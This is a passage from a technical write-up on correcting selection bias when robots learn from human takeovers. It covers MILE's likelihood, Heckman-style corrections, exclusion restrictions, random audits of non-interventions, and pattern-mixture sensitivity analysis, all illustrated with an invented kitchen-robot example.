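MILE's policy loss is inconsistent with its takeover rule. The rule makes a takeover more likely when the human has a good action in mind, but the loss treats the actions at takeovers as ordinary draws from π(a | s), as if the intended action had no effect on whether the human stepped in. The correction below isn't from the paper, but it follows from applying Bayes' rule to the paper's formulas.

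Suppose the human can choose between two actions worth 1 and 0, expects the robot's action to be worth 0, and has an effort cost of 0.5. A noisily rational person has the better action in mind 73% of the time. They then take over with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. When they have the worse action in mind, they take over with probability Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The better action's share among takeovers is therefore

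(0.73 × 0.69) / (0.73 × 0.69 + 0.27 × 0.31) = 86%

A learner that reads this 86% as an ordinary Boltzmann choice infers a gap in value of ln(0.86 / 0.14), or 1.81 using the unrounded probabilities, when the true gap is 1. People who are about to do something unhelpful often don't bother to take over, so the takeovers make people look more decisive than they are. If the learner already knew the values, it would instead overestimate β, the human's reliability, which Ghosal and colleagues found to be more dangerous than underestimating it.

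The corrected likelihood of an action, given that a takeover happened, is

P(a | takeover, s) = π(a | s) Φ(Q(s, a) − R(s) − c) / Σ π(a′ | s) Φ(Q(s, a′) − R(s) − c)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ that the human might have in mind. In the example, this formula gives 86% when the gap is 1, so a learner using it would recover the correct value. To use the timing as well, the learner multiplies this expression by the overall chance of a takeover, which cancels the denominator. A takeover with action a then contributes π(a | s) Φ(Q(s, a) − R(s) − c), and a non-intervention contributes 1 minus the overall chance of a takeover.

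MILE's actual error should be smaller than 0.81, because the intervention loss moves the estimate back toward the true value. With R and c known, minimizing the discrete-action version of its loss gives a gap of about 1.13 in this example. More noise in the takeover rule also reduces the error. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, even the policy loss alone would give a gap of 1.16.

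A wrong effort cost can cause larger errors. The takeover rate in the example is 59%. For three assumed costs, the table shows the gap a learner would infer from this rate alone and the resulting expected share of better actions at takeovers.

| Assumed effort cost | Inferred gap in value | Expected share of better actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1 | 1.48 | 95% |

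The observed share is 86%, so a learner using the corrected likelihood could rule out the other two costs and estimate c from the data, which would be better than setting it by hand. But R and c enter the formula only as a sum, so from this one state the learner can't distinguish a supervisor who finds takeovers tiring from one who expects the robot to do fairly well.

Whether real takeovers need this correction depends on whether people choose an action before they decide to take over. If they choose an action first and then judge whether it is worth the effort, they select on the quality of that action. If they take over because the robot is stuck and only then work out what to do, their actions are ordinary draws from their policy, and MILE's policy loss needs no correction. The pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues supports the second account. Takeovers followed stalled progress,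 and the actions people took were often poor, which suggests little filtering for quality. However, the study used a different task and judged actions only by speed to success, so its evidence is not conclusive.

### Why a Mills ratio doesn't belong in a choice model

MILE's corrected likelihood doesn't address unlogged causes of takeovers. If an unlogged slip of a cup prompts a takeover and also changes which correction the supervisor prefers, the corrections come from an unrepresentative set of moments. An obvious idea is to add the inverse Mills ratio to the action values in the Boltzmann formula.

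Heckman's correction is invalid for the Boltzmann model because it adjusts only for the average error at takeovers. That is enough to remove the bias in a linear regression, but the Boltzmann formula is nonlinear, so its choice probabilities depend on more than the average. For example, suppose the better of two actions has an advantage of 0 at half of the takeovers and 4 at the other half. The human picks it 50% of the time in the first half and 98% in the second, or 74% overall. If the advantage were 2 at every takeover, the average would be the same, but the human would pick the better action 88% of the time.

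Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, measured the bias in a closely related model with a yes-or-no outcome. They simulated 500 samples of 1,000 people. About 64% of the people selected themselves into each sample, and the errors had a correlation of 0.6.

| Method | Effect of the feature (true value 0.75) | Intercept (true value −1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore selection | 0.73 | −0.79 |
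| Add a Mills ratio | 0.82 | −1.08 |
| Joint likelihood | 0.75 | −1.00 |

Adding the ratio improved the estimate of the intercept but made the estimate of the feature's effect worse than with no correction. For a robot, the feature might be distance from the laptop, and the robot uses the estimated effect to choose a path. *Estimating Probit Models with Self-Selected Treatments*, a study of medical outcomes such as mortality, also shows the limits of a two-step procedure.

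A valid joint likelihood treats the unlogged cause as a hidden variable ε with a standard normal distribution. Once ε is fixed, the choice of action and the decision to take over are independent, so the model multiplies their probabilities and averages over ε:

takeover with action a: ∫ P(a | s, ε) P(takeover | s, ε) φ(ε) dε

non-intervention: ∫ [1 − P(takeover | s, ε)] φ(ε) dε

The computer approximates each integral by averaging over random draws of ε. ε has to favour some actions over others, for instance by raising the value of slowing down when the cup is slipping, because an ε that lowered every action's value by the same amount would cancel out of the Boltzmann formula. To allow for selection on the intended action as well, the takeover probability can depend on a, as it does in MILE.

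The joint likelihood can be hard to maximize. Freedman and Sekhon found that standard software often stopped well short of the best-fitting values, especially when the features had weak effects. They also proved that the correlation can't be recovered if the features affect neither selection nor the outcome. A neural network that represents a reward has far more parameters than their model, so these difficulties are likely to get worse.

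### BiasCorr and labels missing not at random

Machine-learning researchers have tried a joint likelihood of this kind on ordinary classification. In *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, Mai, Du and colleagues (2023) started from a version by the econometrician William Greene, which handles yes-or-no labels with the same kind of hidden variable. They argue that it trains classifiers poorly because examples without labels contribute nothing to the gradient for the prediction weights. This isn't necessarily a defect, since in Heckman's likelihood too, a moment without a score informs only the selection equation.

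Their algorithm, BiasCorr, fills in the missing labels. One model estimates each example's chance of having a label, and another, trained on the labelled examples, predicts the labels of the rest. BiasCorr then refits Greene's likelihood with these predictions included at reduced weight. The table shows accuracy on test data, with a range for BiasCorr because Mai and colleagues tried four combinations of models.

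| Dataset | Share of labels missing | All labels known | Ignore selection | Greene's method | BiasCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 75% | 86.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 69.8–85.8% |
| German credit records | 23% | 72.7% | 69.3% | 69.7% | 71.0–71.6% |
| Drug-use survey | 65% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 67.4–69.2% |

The improvement on the census records is large, but these tests are weak evidence about takeovers. The researchers removed labels based on recorded features, for example by keeping labels only for people with more than 12 years of education. By the paper's definition, labels removed this way are missing at random. The tests include nothing like a supervisor reacting to a slip that no sensor registers.

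The predicted scores are also biased when selection is strong. A model trained on the kitchen robot's takeover scores would predict 5.22 for the unscored moments, whose true average is 3.77. Training on those predictions would reinforce the bias.

### When the assumptions fail

All these corrections infer the missing scores from the shape of an assumed model, and the most familiar assumption is a normal curve. Suppose the supervisor's impression of the robot is usually mild but occasionally terrible, so that V follows an exponential curve, shifted and scaled to keep the same mean and standard deviation. If the takeover rates and the correlation stay the same, the scores average 4.55 for glass and 5.47 for plastic. The two-step method then estimates the true shortfall at 3.55 instead of 4.0. That is closer than either raw average, but it makes the robot look too good. The estimated correlation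 would be nearly 0.9, plausible enough that an analyst might not notice anything wrong.

Adkins and Hill describe a more flexible version of the model by van der Klaauw and Koning (2003), which replaces the normal curve with an adjustable one and uses it to test for normality. In simulations, the adjustable curve also reduced the bias that arises when the spread of the errors varies. However, a model that assumes less about the shape of the errors depends more on having a variable that affects only takeovers.

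Heckman's probit model and MILE's takeover rule also depend only on the features supplied for the current moment, so if people react to stalled progress, those features have to include recent history. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation, although in their robot-arm simulations they gave the networks the previous three timesteps as well as the current one. Three steps may be too few to reveal a stall. A longer history is easy to add to Heckman's probit model, but it won't fully solve the problem if the supervisor is reacting to a series of earlier shortfalls that nobody scored.

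Successive timesteps aren't independent either. Suppose a log has 10,000 steps in 200 episodes of 50 steps each, and takeover indicators within an episode have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of a 16% takeover rate is then 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the steps were independent. Resampling whole episodes instead of single steps gives more accurate standard errors.

A related bias remains after resampling. Once the kitchen supervisor has grabbed the joystick, they hold it until the cup is past the laptop, and each of those steps looks like a new takeover in the log. MILE's intervention loss covers every timestep, including these. But deciding to keep control is different from deciding to take it, because the supervisor has already made the effort of taking over. An analyst estimating the takeover rule should therefore leave out the steps at which the supervisor already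 had control.

The hardest assumption to check is that the reward model has the right form. The inverse Mills ratio is almost a straight line over much of its range, so slight curvature in the true reward can look like selection bias. In a hypothetical case, the robot passes the laptop at three equally spaced distances, and the true average shortfalls are 5.0, 4.0 and 3.1 from nearest to farthest. The supervisor takes over at random within each distance, at rates of 50%, 16% and 2.3%, so there is no selection bias and the average scores are correct.

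An analyst who assumes that the shortfall decreases linearly with distance, and uses distance in both equations, will find that the data depart from that line by a tenth of a point. The regression can fit this departure only through the Mills ratio, whose coefficient becomes 0.83, about as large as the true selection effect in the running example. Correcting for this spurious effect changes the scores from 5.0, 4.0 and 3.1 to 4.3, 2.7 and 1.1. A larger log would make these wrong estimates more precise, and the test for selection bias would eventually be significant even though there is no selection effect.

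## Exclusion restrictions and random audits

The two-step estimator recovered the kitchen robot's true shortfall because the cup's material changed how often the supervisor took over but not how well the robot carried the cup. Such a variable provides an exclusion restriction, meaning it belongs in the takeover equation but not in the shortfall equation. Real logs rarely contain such a variable. An analyst can create one by randomizing something that makes takeovers more or less likely, or collect the missing data by scoring some of the moments when nobody took over.

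### Identification by functional form

If the same features x appear in both equations, the average score at takeovers is

average score = xβ + ρσ × λ(xγ)

where λ(xγ) is the inverse Mills ratio for a moment with those features. If λ were a straight line, the second term would just add another multiple of x, and no amount of data could separate the effect of the features from the effect of selection. The model can separate them only because λ curves, and the shape of the curve comes from the assumption of normal errors. Econometricians call this identification by functional form.

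The curve is so slight that, at the three laptop distances used earlier, with takeover rates of 50%, 16% and 2.3%, the middle ratio is only 0.06 below a straight line between the other two. With 100 scores at each distance and a true ρσ of 0.8, estimating ρσ from the curve alone gives a standard error of about 1.4. Comparing 100 scores for glass cups with 100 for plastic gives a standard error of 0.14. Matching that precision from the curve would take about 10,000 scores at each distance.

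Simulations in *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) show the same problem. Each used 500 cases, a true slope of 1 and a correlation of −0.7 between the errors. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Simulation | Slope (true value 1) | Correlation (true value −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| With an exclusion restriction | 0.73 (0.16) | −0.54 (0.15) |
| Without one, feature from 0 to 1 | 1.40 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.73) |
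| Without one, feature from −5 to 5 | 0.95 (0.05) | −0.77 (0.09) |

Each row comes from a single simulated dataset, so the standard errors matter more than how close each estimate came to the truth. In the second row, the correlation is so uncertain that the data are consistent with strong selection in either direction. The wider range in the third row restored precision because almost every outcome at one end of the range was observed and needed no correction. A takeover log is unlikely to contain such a range, since few situations make a takeover nearly certain.

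An exclusion restriction doesn't protect against bias from assuming the wrong error distribution. Toomet and Henningsen also simulated a model with two possible outcomes, only one of which is observed for each case. With strongly skewed errors and a valid exclusion restriction, one intercept was estimated at −0.71 (standard error 0.04), although its true value was 0. The kitchen robot's mean shortfall depends on the intercept, so this kind of bias would directly affect its estimate.

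Some newer methods need neither normal errors nor an excluded variable. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) requires at least one continuous feature, and *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) restricts the form of the selection equation instead. Both still assume a form for the outcome equation, so if a nonlinear reward is modelled as linear, the nonlinearity could be mistaken for selection bias.

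### What a valid variable must do

A valid variable has to change the takeover rate, which researchers can confirm from the log. It must have no other link to the shortfall, so the robot has to behave equally well whatever value the variable takes. The supervisor must also give the same behaviour the same score whatever the variable's value. Randomizing the variable keeps it unrelated to the robot's behaviour up to the takeover, but the variable could still influence the supervisor's judgement.

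Survey researchers have created such variables deliberately. *Constructive Proposals for Dealing with Attrition* (DiNardo, McCrary and Sanbonmatsu, 2006) suggested randomizing how hard interviewers try to reach each person. It used data from Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that gave housing vouchers to families in poor neighbourhoods, where a random 30% of participants had received more intensive follow-up. The published version, *A Practical Proactive Proposal for Dealing with Attrition* (DiNardo, Matsudaira and colleagues, 2021), obtained estimates close to those from complete administrative records. This was an easy test, because about 90% of people responded and the 2006 paper had found little bias to correct.

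### Five candidates

No published study appears to have used any of the following variables as an exclusion restriction for takeovers, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

An experimenter could randomize the effort of taking over by placing the joystick within reach in some episodes and across the room in others. In *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions*, Assarioti, van Beers and colleagues (2025) asked students to judge moving dots and tilted patterns by sliding a stylus to one of two buttons, about 15 or 39 cm away. The nearer side changed at random, and the students' answers were biased toward it in both tasks. But effort may also change what people perceive. In *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017) gradually increased the resistance on one hand, and most participants didn't notice. Participants became less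 likely to report motion in the direction that required the harder movement, and the bias carried over to answers they gave aloud.

A supervisor with a distant joystick might therefore also score borderline behaviour more leniently. The biases in these experiments were small, but they affected ambiguous cases, where effort is also most likely to decide whether someone takes over. Having a second person score the moments from video would avoid the problem. That person should score the moment when the supervisor set off for the joystick, because the robot's behaviour may have got worse by the time the supervisor arrived.

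A randomly assigned side task would probably affect takeovers too. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found, in a driving simulator with 32 participants, that varied side tasks and frequent switching between them influenced how well people took over. But a side task may block the supervisor's attention instead of raising their limit. Suppose it makes the kitchen supervisor miss half of all moments at random. The takeover rate falls from 16% to 8%, but the average score at takeovers stays at 5.22 because the watched moments are a random sample of all moments. Even though the task was randomly assigned, a normal selection model would estimate no selection bias from the unchanged score and wrongly report 5.22 as the overall mean.

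Random alerts, such as a beep that prompts the supervisor to check the robot, would increase takeovers. But an alert suggests that something is wrong, so the supervisor may look for faults and score more harshly. If the experimenter explains that the alerts are random, supervisors may start to ignore them, which would make the alerts a weak instrument. People also need time to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on automated driving, cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. By the time the supervisor takes over, the robot may be doing something different from when the alert sounded.

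Time on shift is easy to record, but it is probably the worst of the five. Fatigue can make takeovers rarer, but it can also make corrections and scores less accurate. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who supervise machines that rarely fail can have trouble understanding a failure and choosing a response. Preferences inferred from steering would then seem to change over the day. The effect on takeovers may also be weak, since *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that attention doesn't always decline with time. If the robot learns during the shift, its shortfall also changes with the hour.

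The last candidate is control latency, the delay between moving the joystick and seeing the robot respond. In a simulated driving study, *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds produced no significant difference in crashes, completion time or workload. An earlier study it cites found clear degradation at 250 milliseconds. A short delay may therefore leave takeovers unchanged, while a long one also harms the corrections. *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays* reports that delay also reduces operators' situational awareness. Some supervisors may take over less because the controls are unpleasant, while others may take over earlier to allow for the lag.

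Randomizing the joystick's distance and having a second person score from video looks like the best of these options. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes that credible variables of this kind are also hard to find in economics.

### Supervisors near their limit

Suppose that moving the joystick closer raises the kitchen supervisor's takeover rate from 16% to 30%. The average score falls from 5.22 to 4.93, because the extra takeovers happen at milder moments. The average shortfall at those extra moments is

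(0.30 × 4.93 − 0.16 × 5.22) / 0.14 = 4.60

This calculation assumes only that a closer joystick never discourages a takeover and doesn't affect the shortfall or its score, so it doesn't require a normal curve. But it gives no information about the remaining 70% of moments, which average 3.60 in the example. To get the overall mean of 4.0 from these results, the analyst still has to assume a shape for the errors.

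With an exclusion restriction, the analyst therefore learns only about supervisors whose decision to take over depends on the effort required. The analyst learns nothing from people who never take over, like the web-agent users whom Guo and colleagues left out of their models, or from people who take over at the same moments wherever the joystick is. In pooled logs, the extra takeovers that occur when the joystick is easier to reach come mostly from the people who mind the effort most, and their standards may not be typical.

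A weak variable also gives unstable estimates. If the closer joystick raises the takeover rate only from 16% to 18%, the average score falls from 5.22 to 5.17. The analyst estimates ρσ by dividing this small difference by the difference in the inverse Mills ratio, which is also small. With 500 scores in each group, the standard error of the estimate is 0.66, compared with 0.12 when the rate rises to 30%.

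A weak variable also makes the estimate more sensitive to small violations of the exclusion restriction. Suppose the closer joystick also makes the supervisor score 0.05 points more harshly. With the weak variable, this almost cancels the difference between the groups, and the estimated mean shortfall is 5.13, close to the uncorrected 5.22. With the stronger variable, the estimate under the same violation is 4.21. A larger log would reduce the standard error but not the bias from the violation.

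### Scoring a random sample of non-interventions

DiNardo and colleagues assume that the correction for selection is added to the outcome and depends only on the chance of observing it. Without that assumption, the population mean can be recovered only if some value of the variable makes observation certain. A random audit makes observation certain for a random sample of non-interventions by having someone score all of them.

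The idea comes from survey research. In a 1946 article, excerpted and reprinted in 2004 as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed following a mail survey with a second sample drawn from the people who hadn't replied. Interviewers would make a costlier effort to reach everyone in that sample. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) trace the underlying method, double sampling, to a 1938 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*.

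In the kitchen example, the shortfall at non-interventions has a mean of 3.77 and a standard deviation of 0.87. A random sample of 100 non-interventions estimates that mean with a standard error of about 0.09. Non-interventions make up 84% of all moments, so the audit adds about ±0.14 to the 95% interval for the overall mean. The 3.77 now comes from data, and the estimate of the overall mean is again 4.0.

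If the log covers 10,000 independent moments, the audit accounts for about 99% of the remaining uncertainty under the variance formula that Coppock and colleagues use. Collecting more takeovers would hardly narrow the interval, while collecting four times as many audit scores would halve it. The audited moments should come from different episodes, since neighbouring timesteps are nearly identical.

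A random audit requires no assumptions about the supervisor's limit, attention or mood. It can also be used to test a selection model. The two-step method was off by 0.45 points when the supervisor's impression wasn't normally distributed, and an audit of 100 moments would detect an error that large.

*A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes the use of this approach in a mail survey in two US states. The survey got about 53,000 replies, with response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 people who hadn't replied and got answers from more than 90% of them, mainly by using a shorter questionnaire.

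Audits are often incomplete. If the camera's view was blocked at 10 of the 100 sampled moments, the scores at those moments could be anything from 0 to 10. Those 10 represent 8.4% of all moments, so the overall mean would have a range 0.84 points wide, before allowing for sampling error. With no audit, the range would be ten times as wide. Coppock and colleagues show in simulations that this range narrows with a higher completion rate but not with a larger sample.

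### Hindsight and changed judgement

An audit requires what Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability, meaning that a moment must get the same score in the follow-up as it would have got originally. They note that this can fail if researchers change how they collect the answers or leave a long gap between the two rounds. It could also fail for the kitchen robot, because the original scores come from a supervisor who has just grabbed the joystick, while the audit scores might come from someone watching a replay.

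A reviewer who watches the whole replay knows whether the cup spilled, and may judge a risky movement too kindly because nothing happened. A supervisor who takes over never sees how the robot's own plan would have ended. Stopping each replay at the sampled moment would make the two situations more alike. The reviewer should also score some takeovers in the same way, without knowing that they were takeovers, so that the analyst can compare replay scores with live ones. This check matters because replay scores that were 0.3 points too low would make the overall mean 0.25 points too low, which is more than the audit's sampling error.

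The alternative is to ask the supervisor on the spot. This avoids hindsight, but a person who has to give a score may notice faults they would otherwise have ignored, and frequent questions may make them more vigilant afterwards. They also have less time to think than they would with a replay. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) argues that reviewing a decision is easier than making one in real time, when tiredness, carelessness or network delay can interfere.

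Someone other than the supervisor can do the scoring. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) suggests that researchers can sometimes recover a missing outcome by reviewing patients' charts instead of interviewing them. In the kitchen example, a reviewer could similarly measure how far the cup tilted. But if the goal is to learn what a particular supervisor wants, another person's scores may reflect different preferences.

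### Rare disasters and withheld takeovers

A small audit will usually miss rare events. If one non-intervention in 1,000 ends with a ruined laptop, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of including none. On the 0 to 10 scale, these events hardly change the mean. But if the supervisor considers a ruined laptop to be 1,000 points worse than perfect behaviour, they add about 0.84 to the mean shortfall, and most audits would give a narrow interval that excludes the true mean.

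One remedy is to sample dangerous situations, such as moments near electronics, more heavily and weight each score by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Analysts should also check every known accident rather than rely on the sample to include it. This approach would still miss events that are both rare and unrecorded.

An audit leaves every takeover in place, so it adds no physical risk, but it can't show what the robot would have done if the supervisor hadn't intervened. To learn that, supervisors would have to withhold some takeovers at random, which is unacceptable when the robot is moving a full cup toward a laptop. It may be reasonable in a simulator or with an empty cup. Zhao and colleagues already told operators to let the robot continue after some severe deviations, although they didn't choose those cases at random.

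### Queries from the machine

A robot that asks for feedback can carry out the audit itself. If it asks at randomly chosen moments, the scores it receives are a fair sample. If it asks more often in some situations, the analyst can correct for this exactly, as long as the log records the probability of each request.

In the earlier variant of the kitchen example, the robot spends 20% of its time near electronics, where the shortfall averages 6, and the rest elsewhere, where it averages 3.5. Suppose the robot asks for a score at every moment near electronics and at a random 5% of other moments. The raw average of the scores is 5.58. Counting each score from elsewhere 20 times gives the correct average of 4.0. This works even if the shortfall depends on things missing from the log, because those things didn't affect when the robot asked.

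Knowing the selection rule isn't enough to correct the bias if the rule never selects some moments. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025), a simulated robot arm requests help only when its progress stalls or reverses. The log therefore has no feedback from moments when the robot was progressing well. Giving all other moments a small chance of triggering a request would fix this.

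Requesting feedback at random times may reduce performance only slightly. In Muraleedharan and Anamika's cube-picking task, the robot succeeded 100% of the time with either the selective rule or random requests, and both used about 13% of the feedback budget. Without feedback, it succeeded 61% of the time. They point out that the task was deliberately simple, so many request times were about equally useful. Better timing may matter more in harder tasks, and a rule that mixes selective and random requests would then be a sensible compromise.

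Some machine rules also reproduce human selection. Cai and colleagues train their robot to ask for help when people would take over, so if people overlook a kind of error, the robot may learn not to ask about it. Xue and colleagues have the person judge whether each request was justified. These judgments can correct needless requests, but they don't cover moments when the robot should have asked and didn't.

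DAgger, the earliest of these methods, avoids selection by having an expert label every state the learner visits. *Physical AI* describes it as the basic form of expert querying. Labeling every state takes substantial effort. Requesting labels at random keeps much of the statistical benefit with a fraction of the work, provided that people answer the requests. If a busy supervisor ignores some, the log should record which ones, and the analyst should treat them like missing scores in an incomplete audit.

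## Pattern-mixture models for moments without a takeover

A random audit measures the average shortfall at non-interventions. Without one, an analyst has to assume something about the unscored moments. Selection models build the assumption into a takeover rule and an error curve, where it can be hard to see. In a pattern-mixture model, the analyst states it directly, for example as "the robot is 1.5 points better when nobody takes over".

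### Two ways to divide the problem

As before, Y is the shortfall and D is the takeover indicator. There are two ways to factor their joint distribution:

selection model: p(Y, D) = p(Y) × P(D | Y)

pattern-mixture model: p(Y, D) = P(D) × p(Y | D)

The selection model, which Heckman's method uses, describes the distribution of all shortfalls and then the chance of a takeover at each. The pattern-mixture model gives takeovers and non-interventions separate distributions of shortfalls and weights each by its share of moments. *Pattern-mixture models for multivariate incomplete data* (Little, 1993) models each pattern of missing values separately, which gives explicit formulas for the estimates and separates what the data determine from what they leave open. The kitchen log gives the 16% takeover rate and the distribution of scores at takeovers, so only p(Y | D = 0), the distribution at non-interventions,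 is missing.

The likelihood shows why a longer log wouldn't help. A takeover with score y contributes 0.16 × p(y | D = 1). A non-intervention has no score, so its contribution averages over every score it could have had:

0.84 × ∫ p(y | D = 0) dy = 0.84

Any probability distribution integrates to 1, so the unknown distribution drops out of the likelihood. An average of 3.77 at non-interventions fits the log exactly as well as an average of 1 or 9. To estimate the average, the analyst has to add an identifying restriction, an assumption that ties the missing pattern to an observed one.

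Molenberghs, Thijs and colleagues, in *Strategies to Fit Pattern-Mixture Models*, call this an asset because it forces analysts to think about their assumptions, though some statisticians consider it a drawback. The two-step selection method shows what can happen when they don't. When the supervisor's impression followed an exponential curve, that method put the mean shortfall at 3.55 instead of 4.0. For plastic cups, whose takeover scores averaged 5.47, this implies that the robot was 2.3 points better in moments without a takeover, when the true difference was 1.75. Many supervisors could say whether 2.3 points sounds too large, even though few have an opinion about error curves.

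However, this openness lets an analyst pick whichever restriction gives a convenient answer. A selection model is also more natural when the takeover rule is known, as it is when the machine decides when to ask for help.

### Shifting the unscored moments

The simplest restriction says that the average shortfall is lower by a fixed amount, delta, when nobody takes over. For the kitchen robot:

overall mean = 0.16 × 5.22 + 0.84 × (5.22 − delta) = 5.22 − 0.84 × delta

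Delta is a sensitivity parameter, so it can't be estimated from the log. No published study appears to have estimated it for takeovers, and the values below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Delta | Overall mean | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.22 | Non-interventions are as bad as takeovers |
| 1 | 4.38 | The correction is too small |
| 1.45 | 4.00 | The true values |
| 2 | 3.54 | The correction is too large |
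| 5.22 | 0.84 | Every non-intervention is perfect |

Two mistakes from earlier sections therefore amount to choosing extreme values of delta. Averaging only the takeover scores sets delta to 0, and treating every non-intervention as complete approval sets it to 5.22.

The formula doesn't require a model of the supervisor. If a phone distracts the supervisor during a random half of all moments, the takeover rate falls to 8% and the true delta to 1.33. The formula still gives 5.22 − 0.92 × 1.33, or 4.0. When a random side task had the same effect, the normal selection model incorrectly gave 5.22. But the analyst still has to know that delta has changed.

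Delta can also differ between situations. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation*, note that it can vary between the arms of a clinical trial, for example. For the glass and plastic cups, with takeover rates of 50% and 16%, the true deltas are 1.28 and 1.45:

glass: 4.64 − 0.50 × 1.28 = 4.00

plastic: 5.22 − 0.84 × 1.45 = 4.00

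Using the same delta for both materials still changes the comparison, because delta applies to a larger share of the plastic moments. With a delta of 1, the estimates are 4.14 for glass and 4.38 for plastic, and the false difference between them shrinks from 0.58 to 0.24.

Subtracting a fixed amount can produce impossible scores, such as −0.45 for a moment that would otherwise have scored 1. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes multiplying by a factor instead. In the kitchen example, the correct factor is 0.72, since 3.77 is 72% of 5.22.

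### Tilting the choice of action

Many logs record corrections but no scores. The missing value is then the action the supervisor would have chosen at a moment when they left the robot alone, and nobody can subtract 1.45 from "steer left". For an outcome with two possible values, *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* instead uses delta to shift the log-odds. The same idea extends to any number of actions through exponential tilting:

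P(a | no takeover) ∝ P(a | takeover) × exp(−delta_a)

Here delta_a is the amount by which takeovers over-represent action a.

Suppose the kitchen supervisor steers the robot wide of the laptop at 80% of takeovers and slows it down at the other 20%. If takeovers over-represent steering by a delta of 1, the supervisor would have steered at 60% of non-interventions and at 63% of all moments. With a delta of 2, the supervisor would have steered at 42% of all moments and preferred to slow down at the rest. A reward learned only from the corrections would then wrongly favour steering.

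Tilting fits the Boltzmann model of noisy rationality well, because multiplying an action's probability by exp(−delta_a) is the same as subtracting delta_a from its value. Delta therefore has the same units as the reward, and adding the same amount to every action's delta leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The equivalence is derived here from the tilting and Boltzmann formulas and is not a published result about takeovers.

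Analysts can tilt numerical scores as well. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption*, multiply the odds that a value is missing by the exponential of delta times the value. They suggest judging delta against the effect of an observed variable. For example, if a one-point rise in a logged measure of stalling adds 2 to the log-odds of a takeover, a delta of magnitude 1 means a one-point rise in the unscored shortfall changes the log-odds by half as much.

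Shifting and tilting are closely related. If scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same variance, *How much can we learn about missing data?* shows that the difference in means divided by the variance gives the slope of the log-odds of a takeover. The kitchen robot's two variances are 0.49 and 0.76, so the relation holds only approximately. Using 0.6 as the common variance, a delta of 1.45 gives a slope of 2.4, so each extra point of shortfall multiplies the odds of a takeover by about 11. An analyst who finds that figure implausible has reason to reconsider the delta.

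Tilting can only reweight observed values, which is a serious limitation for takeovers. If a supervisor takes over exactly when the shortfall passes 5, every recorded score is above 5, so tilting cannot produce an average of 3.71 at non-interventions, but a shift can.

### Asking supervisors for delta

Delta can't be estimated from the log, so someone has to choose it. *Evaluation of a weighting approach for performing sensitivity analysis after multiple imputation* tested a graphical method for choosing a range of deltas from the available data, but in simulations the range did not include the true value. The paper recommends asking experts, who should draw on outside evidence where they can.

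Mason, Gomes and colleagues (2017) built a web tool for this purpose, described in *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials*. They used it in a trial comparing two emergency treatments for a ruptured aorta, in which 21% of surviving patients had not completed a quality-of-life questionnaire after three months. The tool showed experts the score of a typical patient who had returned the questionnaire. The experts then used sliders to give the likely score of a similar patient who had not, and how uncertain they were. Of the 46 surgeons, nurses and other trial staff invited, 26 completed the exercise.

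On average, the experts expected lower scores from the patients who hadn't responded. Including the experts' answers changed the estimated benefit of one treatment only from 0.062 to 0.076, but made the 95% interval nearly twice as wide. The wider interval seems to reflect the uncertainty better, since the narrower one was calculated as if the missing-at-random assumption were certain.

A similar tool could show kitchen supervisors a takeover they scored at 5 and ask for the likely score of a typical moment in the same situation when they left the robot alone. Suppose their answers average 1.5 points lower, and their uncertainty about this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated overall mean is then 3.96, with a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 4.8 from that uncertainty alone. The interval is so wide because delta applies to 84% of moments, compared with about a fifth of patients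 in the trial.

The question used to elicit delta has to match the analysis. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a marginal delta, which compares all missing cases with all observed ones, from a conditional delta, which compares missing and observed cases with the same recorded features. People find the marginal delta easier to judge, but a model that already adjusts for logged features requires the conditional one.

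Confusing the conditional and marginal deltas counts the same difference twice. In the earlier variant where the robot does worse near electronics, takeovers are random within each area, so the conditional delta is 0. The marginal delta is 1.19 because takeovers come disproportionately from the harder area. An analyst who reweights by area and then subtracts 1.19 from the unscored moments gets an overall mean of 3.0 instead of 4.0.

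Supervisors are also less neutral than outside experts. Giving a delta near 0 means admitting that they left the robot alone when it was doing badly, so they may exaggerate delta. They also can't describe moments when they were looking at a phone. Scoring even 20 randomly chosen non-interventions would estimate their average with a standard error of about 0.2, compared with the supervisors' 0.5. Elicitation is therefore most useful for old logs without video, which can no longer be audited.

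### Why a good fit doesn't settle the question

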